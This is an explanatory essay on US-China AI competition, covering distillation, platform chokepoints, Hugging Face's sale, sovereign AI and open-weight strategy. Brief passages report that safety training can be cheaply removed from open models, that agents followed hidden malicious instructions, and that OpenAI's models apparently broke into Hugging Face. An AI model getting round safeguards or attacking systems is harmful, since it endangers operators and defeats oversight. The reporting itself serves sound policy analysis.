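Distillers need access to a model to learn from it, and Epoch AI points out that leading companies could keep their most powerful models to themselves or limit them to selected customers. Some have begun to do this, though mainly out of concern about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security holes in software, and offered it only to chosen organisations so that they could repair their systems first.

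On 1 September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities under the company's own safety rules. It then began selling Astra widely, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full capabilities. This protects the hacking skills from distillation, because refusals don't demonstrate them. Distillers can still learn from everything else Astra does. The weights still contain the hacking skills, so the restriction doesn't help if someone steals the weights.

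Lambert doubts that Mythos needed such caution. He thinks that even publishing its weights would have done relatively minor harm. But he expects far more dangerous models later, and thinks it is very safe for the best models to spend several months under controlled access before open-weight models catch up.

Holding a model back is expensive because a developer has only a short time to recoup its spending on training and research. If a new model would bring in $500 million a month for the six months before competitors match it, holding it back for the first three would cost $1.5 billion, half of that revenue. A rival seeking to distill the model would start three months later, so the country would gain about three months of extra lead.

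Refusing even particular customers can cost a company a lot of money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

The company bears these losses while the country gets most of the security benefit, an externality of the kind Ding and Dafoe describe. Companies will therefore tend to hold models back less than a government worried about China would like. They will also be reluctant to hold back alone, since a competitor that releases a similar model would take their customers and give distillers a model to train on anyway.

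If the US government made every company hold back its better models, American businesses and armed forces would have to wait for them too. If Ding is right that adoption decides great-power competitions, three months of lost use at home could hurt the United States more than a three-month delay would hurt China.

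## Can platforms be used to shut rivals out?

Cutting a country off from a platform could do more damage than withholding a single model, because people build their own products on platforms. American companies run most of the platforms that AI developers use, including the software for programming chips, the large clouds and model services, and the main site for sharing models. The US government could order these companies to turn Chinese users away. The harm would depend on what those users lost, what they could use instead, and how long switching would take.

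### Why users stay

Switching costs are what a user has to spend to leave a platform, for instance on rewriting programs, moving data and retraining staff. Network effects make a platform more useful as more people join it, so even a user who could leave cheaply may want to stay.

Suppose a model-sharing site gives each user the value of its features, plus 1 point for every million users. An American site has features worth 10 points and 18 million users, 5 million of them Chinese. A Chinese site has features worth 8 points and 2 million users. The American site is worth 28 points to each user and the Chinese one 10, so nobody wants to leave the American site.

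If Washington expels the 5 million and they all join the Chinese site, that site's value to each of them rises to 15 points. They lose 13 points each, less than the 18 that any of them would have lost by moving alone. The 13 million people still on the American site lose 5 points each because it has fewer users. In this invented case, the two groups lose the same total. The expulsion also gives the Chinese site a network it could hardly have built by itself.

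*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how governments exploit global networks. These networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records and trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to collect payment for its oil.

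Farrell and Newman add that the state needs laws and agencies capable of using the hub. The two effects also conflict, since a government learns nothing from users it has expelled.

### Programming software

Most AI developers write their models with PyTorch, a free toolkit that Meta created and handed to a foundation in 2022. A developer writes an instruction such as "multiply these two grids of numbers", and PyTorch passes it to lower-level software for the chip in use. That software is CUDA for Nvidia's chips and CANN for Huawei's Ascend chips. According to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), CUDA benefits from a network effect, because programmers first support the chips most users already have.

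Barring Chinese developers from PyTorch would achieve little, because its code is public and anyone with a copy can keep using and improving it. Cutting Chinese developers off from CUDA, which Nvidia owns, would deny them updates, bug fixes and support for newer chips, but existing copies would still work with the Nvidia chips already in China. CUDA excludes people mainly through hardware, because a company that can't buy Nvidia's chips has little use for programs written for them. Nvidia's licence also forbids translating compiled CUDA programs to run on other companies' chips.

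A company that uses only standard PyTorch commands can, in principle, switch to Huawei's chips by installing Huawei's plug-in and changing a few lines of code. But leading developers write their own small programs, called kernels, for the calculations that take the most time, and they have to rewrite or at least retune these for each type of chip. For V3, DeepSeek also used some of Nvidia's lowest-level instructions to speed up communication between chips, which made the model cheaper to train but tied DeepSeek's training software more closely to Nvidia.

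Chinese software has made the most progress in running finished models. When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, Huawei and another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon, supported it the same day. DeepSeek also published kernels in TileLang, a programming language that makes code easier to move between chips. Training is harder, as DeepSeek's failed attempt with R2 showed. In January 2026 Zhipu released an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Ascend chips, but the model was far smaller than a frontier language model.

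Replacing a platform completely can take more than five years. Google stopped supplying its apps for new Huawei phones after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and Huawei didn't release a phone system without Android code until October 2024. Chinese buyers barely noticed the loss of Google's apps, because China already blocked them. Huawei's sales fell sharply abroad, where buyers expected those apps, and American chip restrictions made the decline worse.

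### Clouds and model services

A cloud company can cut off a customer within hours. The customer may lose both its stored data and the computers that run its business, and a large company usually needs months or years to move to another provider. Inside China, most companies use Alibaba, Huawei or other domestic clouds, so American providers have little leverage over them. Chinese AI developers are more vulnerable to being cut off when they rent restricted chips overseas.

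Model services are easier to replace. A customer's program sends text to an address and gets text back, so switching providers may require little more than changing the address and adjusting the prompts.

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, but developers there could use its models through its API, which lets other programs connect to them. In June 2024 OpenAI gave these developers about two weeks' notice that it would block traffic from China and other unsupported places from 9 July. Within days Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu were offering free usage and help with switching. Microsoft said eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, so the ban didn't end all authorized access.

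Anthropic at first restricted access to Claude mainly by location, so a Chinese company could use it through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by firms from countries where it doesn't offer Claude. Two months later ByteDance removed Claude from Trae, its programming tool for customers outside China. Moonshot and DeepSeek had already designed their services to accept requests in Anthropic's format, so a programmer could keep using Anthropic's coding tool with a Chinese model.

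The customers who switched had to accept weaker models, perhaps half a year behind by the estimates given earlier. Some avoided this by returning through resellers. Chinese companies would have built their own models anyway, but the two bans sent them customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic made those decisions themselves, but in June 2026 the US government directly used a model service as a chokepoint. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic also asked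 Amazon to revoke access through its cloud in all regions.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

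Excluding only foreigners would have been difficult. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that companies build such models into internal tools and autonomous agents, which may automatically pass on a foreign employee's request. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June, and that Anthropic restored global access to Fable on 30 June. Anthropic also agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

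The order showed that the US government can shut down a leading model worldwide in an evening. But Anthropic didn't sell its models in China, so the order mostly affected customers in the United States and friendly countries.

Watching users has probably been more useful against China than expelling them. Anthropic used account data to trace distillation campaigns to Chinese companies. In November 2025 it also reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese government had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic could see this only because the hackers used its service instead of running a downloaded model on their own computers.

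### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, an American company, runs the main website for sharing AI models. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. It says more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. Estrada (2026) takes this as a sign that Nvidia is paying for Hugging Face's position in open AI rather than its current business.

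Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, which had earlier rejected a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly because it didn't want a single dominant investor (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, now says it will remain an "independently neutral platform" within Nvidia, according to DW. Nvidia has promised that users won't need its chips. The sale should close in the first half of 2027. But the US Justice Department has asked whether it would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

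Nvidia could favour its own chips without banning anything. Developers quoted in 钛媒体's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？* worry that search rankings and default settings will steer users towards Nvidia. Guancha similarly suggests that new file formats might work on Nvidia's chips first. Over several years such choices could hurt AMD and Huawei, and a regulator would find them hard to prove.

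The sale changes less for the US government. Hugging Face was already subject to American law, so Washington could restrict Chinese users or models on the site whoever owned it. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*, Nvidia has warned that restrictions on Chinese models are a risk to the business.

A ban would leave Chinese developers with every model they had already downloaded. They are also used to working without direct access, because China itself blocked Hugging Face in 2023. They can use copies of the site, often by changing one setting, or ModelScope, a similar platform from Alibaba. Guancha reports that ModelScope had 25 million registered users and 170,000 models in March 2026. That is more users than Hugging Face has, but a small fraction as many models.

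Chinese companies would find it much harder to replace their foreign audience. They publish on ModelScope to reach developers in China and on Hugging Face to reach everyone else, and building another platform that developers worldwide use could take years.

Banning Chinese models from a platform would also hurt its remaining users. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face in 2025, compared with 31 percent for American ones, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*.

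GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea in 2019 to comply with US sanctions. Users lost access to private projects and paid services but could still use public code, and GitHub later obtained a licence to restore full service in Iran. In 2020 China's industry ministry chose a domestic site, Gitee, to help build a national alternative. 钛媒体 reports that Gitee now has more than 14 million developers. Gitee's owner argues that the Hugging Face sale makes the need for independent Chinese platforms more urgent. The company has a financial interest in that argument because it is preparing to sell shares to the public, but the GitHub restrictions show that a US-owned platform can restrict users in other countries.

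### Exporting the American stack

If dependence gives a country leverage, the United States might do better with more foreign customers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages covering the whole "stack" of interdependent chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government helps with diplomacy and financing. Rhodium attributes the timing to China's chip shortage, which gives American companies a chance to win foreign customers before Chinese suppliers can offer as much.

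*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, makes the fullest case for this approach. Egan wants the United States and its closest allies to keep the most powerful data centres while supplying somewhat less capable computing to other partners. She expects this to bring undecided countries closer to Washington, leave less room for Chinese suppliers, and give the United States more say over how others use AI. Her priority partners are the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India, Australia and Britain.

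Egan would pair sales with stricter enforcement of the controls on China and strong safeguards at data centres in the Gulf to keep them from overtaking America's. To reduce partners' desire for frontier computing of their own, she proposes giving them access to useful applications and to technology that protects their data.

There is some evidence that this kind of leverage works. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Rhodium reports that Huawei tried to sell small numbers of Ascend chips in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but the efforts failed under the threat of an American backlash. In these cases the United States kept Chinese products out of other countries. This is different from keeping AI out of China, but it still deprived Huawei of foreign revenue and users.

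### What Rhodium thinks Washington overlooks

Rhodium objects to the assumption that governments will readily give up sovereignty for access to American technology. It also thinks Washington pays too much attention to the parts of the stack where America is strong. It compares China with a bloc made up of the United States, the other G7 countries, the rest of the EU and several partners, including Taiwan and South Korea:

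| Layer | Stronger side | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | China, dominant | Leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical materials |
| Energy | China | Enough power in 2030 for more than twice the US data centre capacity, before allowing for less efficient Chinese chips |
| Chips | US and partners, dominant | TSMC's most advanced capacity is over 11 times that of Huawei and SMIC |
| Cloud | US and partners, dominant | US firms outspent Chinese ones 10 to 1 on data centres in 2025 |
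| Models | Even | China leads in downloads, the US in performance |
| Networks | US and partners, slightly | Huawei and ZTE have about half of 5G radio sales outside China and the G7 |
| Devices | China, dominant | Makes 47 percent of the world's smartphone exports |
| Applications | US and partners, dominant | 37 US online-software firms earn over $1 billion a year; no Chinese firm does |

Because the index relies mostly on market shares, it doesn't directly measure how hard each product is to replace. Still, America's advantage in chips depends on other countries' factories and machines, so a policy that alienates those countries could also weaken the controls on China.

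Rhodium also doubts that models can lock users in. Many companies already use several at once, and sending simple tasks to cheap Chinese models can cut the cost of running AI by up to 90 percent. This limits China's leverage too, since a country that adopts Qwen can easily replace it with an American model. Chips and data centres are much harder to replace, so Beijing will probably try to turn its models' popularity into sales of Chinese hardware and cloud services.

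Even American companies sometimes turn to Chinese models. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff first tried using closed models to respond, but the models' safety rules blocked the requests. The staff then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own machines to contain the attack.

### Sovereign AI

Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for systems that a foreign power can't easily switch off. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* describes several attempts to build such systems. France's defence ministry has hired Mistral to supply AI that keeps military intelligence on French servers. France and the UAE agreed in February 2025 to build a one-gigawatt data centre in France for the UAE's use. Canada committed $2 billion to sovereign infrastructure, but American cloud companies still operate some of the main facilities.

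South Korea is paying domestic companies to build national models, and it has been strict about what counts as one. In January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver from the competition, partly because Naver's entry contained a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme, by contrast, built its latest regional model on Qwen, as the Chinese state newspaper Global Times notes in *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure*.

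The demand for sovereign AI began before the order against Anthropic. Rhodium says the order intensified that demand and strengthened the appeal of open-weight models, which nobody can take back.

Most of these projects replace only part of the stack. Mistral's data centres use Nvidia chips, for example, so France is less dependent on American models but still needs American hardware. Building everything at home would be extremely expensive. In a hypothetical scenario for 2035, Rhodium warns that separate national systems would duplicate one another and sit partly idle, and that governments might accept Chinese money and components to build them. Just Security recommends agreements among trusted countries that guarantee access, which would cost less but still leave each country relying on its partners.

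### Gaining leverage and spending it

Suppose losing American AI services would cost a country $20 billion, while maintaining an alternative would cost it $1 billion a year. If D is the damage from a cut-off, p the chance of one each year, and c the annual cost of an alternative that would prevent the damage, the alternative is worth having when

p × D > c

At a 2 percent risk, the expected loss is $400 million a year, so the country should keep relying on the United States. If it sees Washington cut off somebody else and raises its estimate to 10 percent, the expected loss becomes $2 billion and the alternative is worth paying for. Deeper dependence can also justify the alternative. If D grows to $60 billion, the alternative is worth paying for even at a 2 percent risk.

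Expelling users from a platform uses up the leverage its host gained by admitting them. The threat of expulsion works best before the host carries it out, because users who have been forced to switch have less to lose the next time. Other countries may also prepare to leave, even if the host never meant to threaten them.

China is a poor target for this kind of pressure. It has its own cloud providers and AI models, and its censorship has kept many American services from becoming essential there. Countries such as Britain and Canada are easier to hurt, but the United States wants them as customers and needs several of its allies to enforce chip controls.

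The United States could reassure them with binding promises not to cut off service, which would lower p and make alternatives less attractive. It would keep the revenue and some ability to watch for misuse, but a promise strong enough to convince them would remove much of the threat of a cutoff.

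## Does openness reduce or increase the strategic value of AI?

In July 2026, while American officials were trying to keep AI from China, the Chinese company Moonshot promised to let anyone download its best model. By Ding and Dafoe's formula, publishing a model removes nearly all of its strategic value, because rivals can use it as soon as its owner can. But a country that is behind has little exclusive advantage to lose, and releasing a free model can hurt the leader far more than it hurts that country. Openness can therefore reduce a model's strategic value and still improve the position of the state it comes from.

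### What developers can share

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), pointed out that openness isn't a single choice. A company can publish its code and hide its plans, or do the opposite, and the effects differ:

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | Probably good in the near term, but likely to tighten the race as very advanced AI approaches |
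| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, since it helps society prepare but may spur rivals on |
| Safety methods | Clearly good, provided they don't give away much else |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust between competitors |

Bostrom also mentions data but doesn't assess it separately. His list omits weights, though most of today's argument is about them. Publishing weights probably tightens a race less than publishing the method would, since weights alone are little help in building the next model.

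### How sharing shrinks a lead

If a company is ahead because it has better algorithms and it publishes them promptly, any competitor with enough chips and data can soon do nearly as well. Bostrom therefore expects openness to put more developers close to the frontier, which makes it harder for the leader to be careful.

In his example, a developer needs six months of extra work to make a finished system safe. A company with a nine-month lead could do that work and still be first, but one with a four-month lead would end up two months behind a competitor that skipped the work. The same problem arises if safety measures make a system slower or less capable. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

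Openness also affects which competitors are strongest. When everyone has the same algorithms, compute matters more, and compute tends to go to those who already have money and power. Bostrom saw one situation in which openness could instead help a small group. If chips are plentiful and only one idea is missing, the group could win by adding that idea to everything others have published. Without the published work, it would have to make all the earlier discoveries itself.

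Bostrom thought openness could also make a race calmer, because competitors who expect to share the benefits of AI even if they lose have less reason to rush. But openness won't reassure them if the developer is free to reverse it. He suggested that a developer might start out open and become closed later, which would bring the early benefits of openness but give up most of the reassurance.

### What has happened since 2017

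Events have supported Bostrom on compute, since Chinese developers say chips are their main shortage. Even a free model needs chips to run. Just holding Moonshot's Kimi K3 in memory, at one byte per weight, takes at least 35 H100s, worth about $1 million. Bostrom was also right that openness is easy to reverse. OpenAI made openness part of its brand when it started, but had largely given it up by GPT-4.

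Bostrom's argument that openness shrinks leads is strongest when the leader is the one sharing. Since he made it, the leading developers have mostly closed their models while the followers have opened theirs. When Moonshot publishes a model, OpenAI's lead over Moonshot stays the same, but its lead over everyone who couldn't have built that model shrinks immediately.

His worry about pausing still applies. Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026, so a leading company that paused for six months could be overtaken by an open model. This assumes that open developers would keep up their pace, but they might not, because part of their progress comes from learning from American models.

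Bostrom guessed that openness would slightly speed up AI, but warned that lower profits could reduce spending on research. Dean Ball of OpenAI now makes the argument about profits, calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert agrees that they leave the leading companies with less money to reinvest and make investors less willing to fund them. He welcomes this because slower progress gives society more time to prepare, and because cheap models that companies can customise should spread further through the economy. If Jeffrey Ding is right about adoption, that spread could matter more to a country's power than somewhat slower progress at the frontier.

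### What a state can gain by giving a model away

A free model can reach many more users than its developer could serve alone, because other companies can run it on their own chips. Moonshot, for example, soon ran out of capacity to serve K3. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, expected American hosting companies such as Databricks to offer K3 once the weights were published. Moonshot could still sell subscriptions. Publishing weights therefore partly gets around the chip controls, by letting a Chinese company reach foreign users through chips it could not buy. Lambert thinks Chinese officials want to build a large foreign audience first and make money later, as China did with cars and solar panels.

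Outsiders improve an open model by finding faults, adapting it to other chips and writing software that makes it run faster. According to Interconnects, Chinese companies originally published their models mainly to get attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. During the Biden administration, CSET suggested that the United States might benefit most from open development, because most of the people and companies doing it were in America or allied countries. That advantage is weaker now that many of the best models these developers work on are Chinese.

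A widely used model may also influence standards and values. Programmers build tools around it, and its training affects how it answers political questions. DeepSeek's R1, for example, avoided discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. But in February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer such questions. Open weights therefore make it easy to remove a government's influence, although most users probably never do so.

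The remaining benefit is that a free model reduces a rival's profits. Suppose an American company sells $50 billion of AI services a year and spends $20 billion running its models, which leaves $30 billion for research and new models. A Chinese competitor sells $1 billion of services and spends $600 million running its models, which leaves $400 million.

The Chinese company then publishes a model that can do half of the American company's work equally well. Anybody with chips can offer that half, so competition pushes its price down to what it costs to run. The American company loses $15 billion a year, nearly 40 times the Chinese company's maximum loss of $400 million.

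The United States as a whole loses less than the company does. If Americans bought 60 percent of the affected services, they save $9 billion, and customers abroad save the other $6 billion. But customers will spend most of their savings on other things, so the company has half as much as before for its next model.

So far, free models have hurt American companies much less than this. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, wrote in August that K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. But Anthropic reached that revenue despite three years of competition from free models. They argue that DeepSeek's R1 did no economically valuable work, so the real test of free competition has only begun. K3 wasn't especially cheap either. Its launch price was roughly $12 per million tokens, close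 to that of Anthropic's mid-range models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

### Why followers open and leaders close

In the example, the American company would be giving away a product that earns it $30 billion a year, while the Chinese company risks little and gains attention that would be hard to buy. The Chinese company may therefore change its policy as it catches up.

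Meta is the clearest case. It helped make open-weight language models popular with Llama in 2023, and in 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that openness suited Meta because selling access to models wasn't its business. Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, and Meta spent heavily on a new team. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it published. When its next flagship, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, Meta offered it only as a service. It scored 155 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, within three points of the best model then available.

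Alibaba has changed course twice in 2026. It used to publish the weights of its smaller Qwen models and sell access to the largest through its cloud. In July it announced that it would also publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion of them. But by November it had unveiled a newer flagship model without publishing its weights, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

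Some strong companies publish models for other reasons. Bostrom compares them to a mining company that shares a new technique because it owns ore that the technique makes valuable. Nvidia benefits in a similar way, since free models give people more reason to buy its chips. OpenAI and Google also publish models, but not their most capable ones.

Lambert thinks most Chinese developers, like OpenAI and Anthropic, want to build the best model they can. If so, more of them will stop publishing their best work once they have enough paying customers, unless the government persuades them to continue.

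### Beijing's changing position

Until 2026, China's leaders had said little in public about open models. But the week K3 came out, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" and for preventing a "new historical injustice in AI" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Scientific American. Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights on 27 July, and by late August Cloutier and colleagues counted it among the open models.

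Three months after the speech, Beijing proposed controls on some of the same models. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export a model's weights or core know-how if the model met any of three conditions:

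- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. ChinaTalk knew of no Chinese model that had, and the largest were at about a fifth of that.
- It has at least two trillion weights. Four Chinese models did, including K3.
- It is among the world's ten best, which could mean overall performance but also safety, efficiency or popularity.

The draft doesn't cover technology that is already public, so companies have a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect. They could also build models with slightly fewer than two trillion weights, as Nvidia designed chips to score just below the American limits.

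The proposal would not ban open models. The government also plans automatic licences for open-source releases, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet without a licence (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Chinese companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, but as of 20 November it was unclear which activities this requirement covers (Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026)).

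Whatever the final text, Beijing would gain the power to block the release of a model it considered too valuable, which is close to Bostrom's idea of starting open and closing later. That power alone could make Chinese models less attractive abroad. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that Indian companies using DeepSeek or Qwen no longer know whether they will get future versions.

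### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones, including about three months in October 2025 and an average of four months for early 2026. In one week of April 2026, Moonshot released the open Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on the capabilities index, and OpenAI released the closed GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed K2.6's level five months earlier.

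How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill. They were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks in October 2026, and about seven months behind on understanding photos of half-built IKEA furniture. On a different general index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months. But private tests can also make Chinese models look worse than they are, because testers often run them through outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a poorly configured host can hurt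 a model's performance. A lag of four to eight months would fit most of this evidence.

Small models matter too, because few users have 35 H100s. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

### How many people use Chinese models?

No one has a reliable worldwide figure for use. The 41 percent mentioned earlier is a share of Hugging Face downloads, which don't show how much a model is used. One company may download Qwen once and serve a million customers with it, while another's test server may download it a thousand times. Rankings also count each download equally, whatever the model's size. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others.

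Another measure comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. In a December 2025 study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, it reported that Chinese open models had handled about 13 percent of the text passing through it over the previous year, and nearly 30 percent in some weeks. This at least measures use, but it leaves out people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or run models on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service that makes it easy to compare prices, so they probably use cheap models more than other companies do.

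Neither measure shows how much the work people do with a model is worth. A bank that uses Claude to rewrite its payment software may generate less text than a hobbyist who uses DeepSeek to write stories. The figures support the claim that Chinese models have a large foreign audience, but not that many foreign governments or companies depend on them.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Rival militaries can also use open-weight models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese military had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues point out that the company had no practical way to enforce it. Meta called the use unauthorised and the model outdated. A few days later it opened Llama to American defence agencies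 and their contractors.

China's military has since turned to Chinese open models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle using DeepSeek, and that procurement records showed growing interest in DeepSeek across the armed forces. These reports show that military organisations are experimenting with open models, but not that a model has changed how well any unit fights.

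CSET suggests that armed forces may find open models too unreliable for sensitive work and prefer to control the training themselves. An army can't be sure what a foreign developer has put into a model, so the Pentagon may get less out of K3 than the Chinese military got out of Llama. CSET also notes that published weights weaken chip controls. This helps Iran or North Korea more than China, which can now train good models itself.

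Criminals and spies can use the models as well. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

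Users of open weights can cheaply train away a model's refusals. In 2023, for example, a team including members of Palisade Research removed most of the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model for a harmless purpose.

Developers can make this harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns the skill. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models, according to Ding and Anderson, and Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. Removing a skill is more durable than training a model to refuse, but Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, says no method eliminates the risk completely. Removing offensive skills may also make the model worse at defence, since finding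 a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to attack.

### Would closing the models help?

Lambert's main reply in Interconnects is that keeping models closed only delays the danger, because open models will eventually reach every dangerous level of ability. Society has to prepare, he argues, whether that takes three months or nine. He worries that strict rules would make people think they no longer needed to prepare. But he still wants developers to hold the very best models back for a few months.

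Even a short delay before open models catch up with closed ones is useful if someone uses the time. If a closed model can find a flaw in a power company's software six months before any open model can, the company has six months to repair it. The delay offers less protection against a hostile army, which can wait for the open version.

The US government has mostly supported open models. A Commerce Department report under President Biden recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor open-weight models for risks but not yet restrict them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further. It said that open models could become global standards in business and research, which gave them "geostrategic value", and that the United States needed leading open models founded on American values. It left the decision to publish to the developers. Two weeks later, OpenAI released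 its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

Chinese open models are more controversial. Interconnects, citing Axios, reports that in 2025 officials considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List. They also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. By mid-October 2026 the government had done neither. Zhou describes a narrower approach that combines bans on government purchases, better defences against distillation and support for American open models.

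There are reasonable security arguments for keeping Chinese models out of sensitive systems. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents using a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. In addition, nobody can fully check a model with trillions of parameters for hidden behaviour.

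A general ban would keep free models from American companies while the rest of the world went on using them. Unlike the controls on chips, it wouldn't keep anything from China. Lambert adds that it would leave American defenders with models that refuse many security tasks, while attackers abroad would have models that don't. Hugging Face ran into this problem during the attack in July.

A ban would also be hard to enforce. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The government could order Hugging Face to remove K3 and cloud companies to stop hosting it. It would have much more trouble finding a copy that an American company had already downloaded to its own computers.

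## Is the competition in AI an arms race?

American officials often describe the competition with China over AI as a race, and some call it an arms race. Unlike a race that ends when somebody wins, an arms race may never end, and it can leave both sides poorer and no safer than before. Which description fits AI depends partly on how long a country can keep its AI from its rivals.

### What counts as an arms race

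In 1958 the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a competition in which two states or alliances keep adding to their weapons in peacetime because their aims conflict or they fear each other. They may compete in quantity, by building more of the same weapons, or in quality, by replacing old weapons with better ones. Huntington thought that competition in quality tends towards equality, because rivals at a similar technical level soon match each new weapon. Rivals couldn't catch up this way if the inventor could keep the weapon to itself.

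Colin Gray added in 1971 that in an arms race, each side plans its forces with the other's in mind and expands or improves them quickly. In *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (1998), Barry Buzan and Eric Herring placed arms races at one end of a scale, with states that merely keep their forces up to date at the other. They also pointed out that a build-up can have causes besides a foreign rival, such as pressure from arms makers or civilian inventions that make old weapons obsolete.

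These definitions suggest four tests. The competitors have to be rivals, compete in military power, react to each other, and arm abnormally fast.

### Rivals, weapons and reactions

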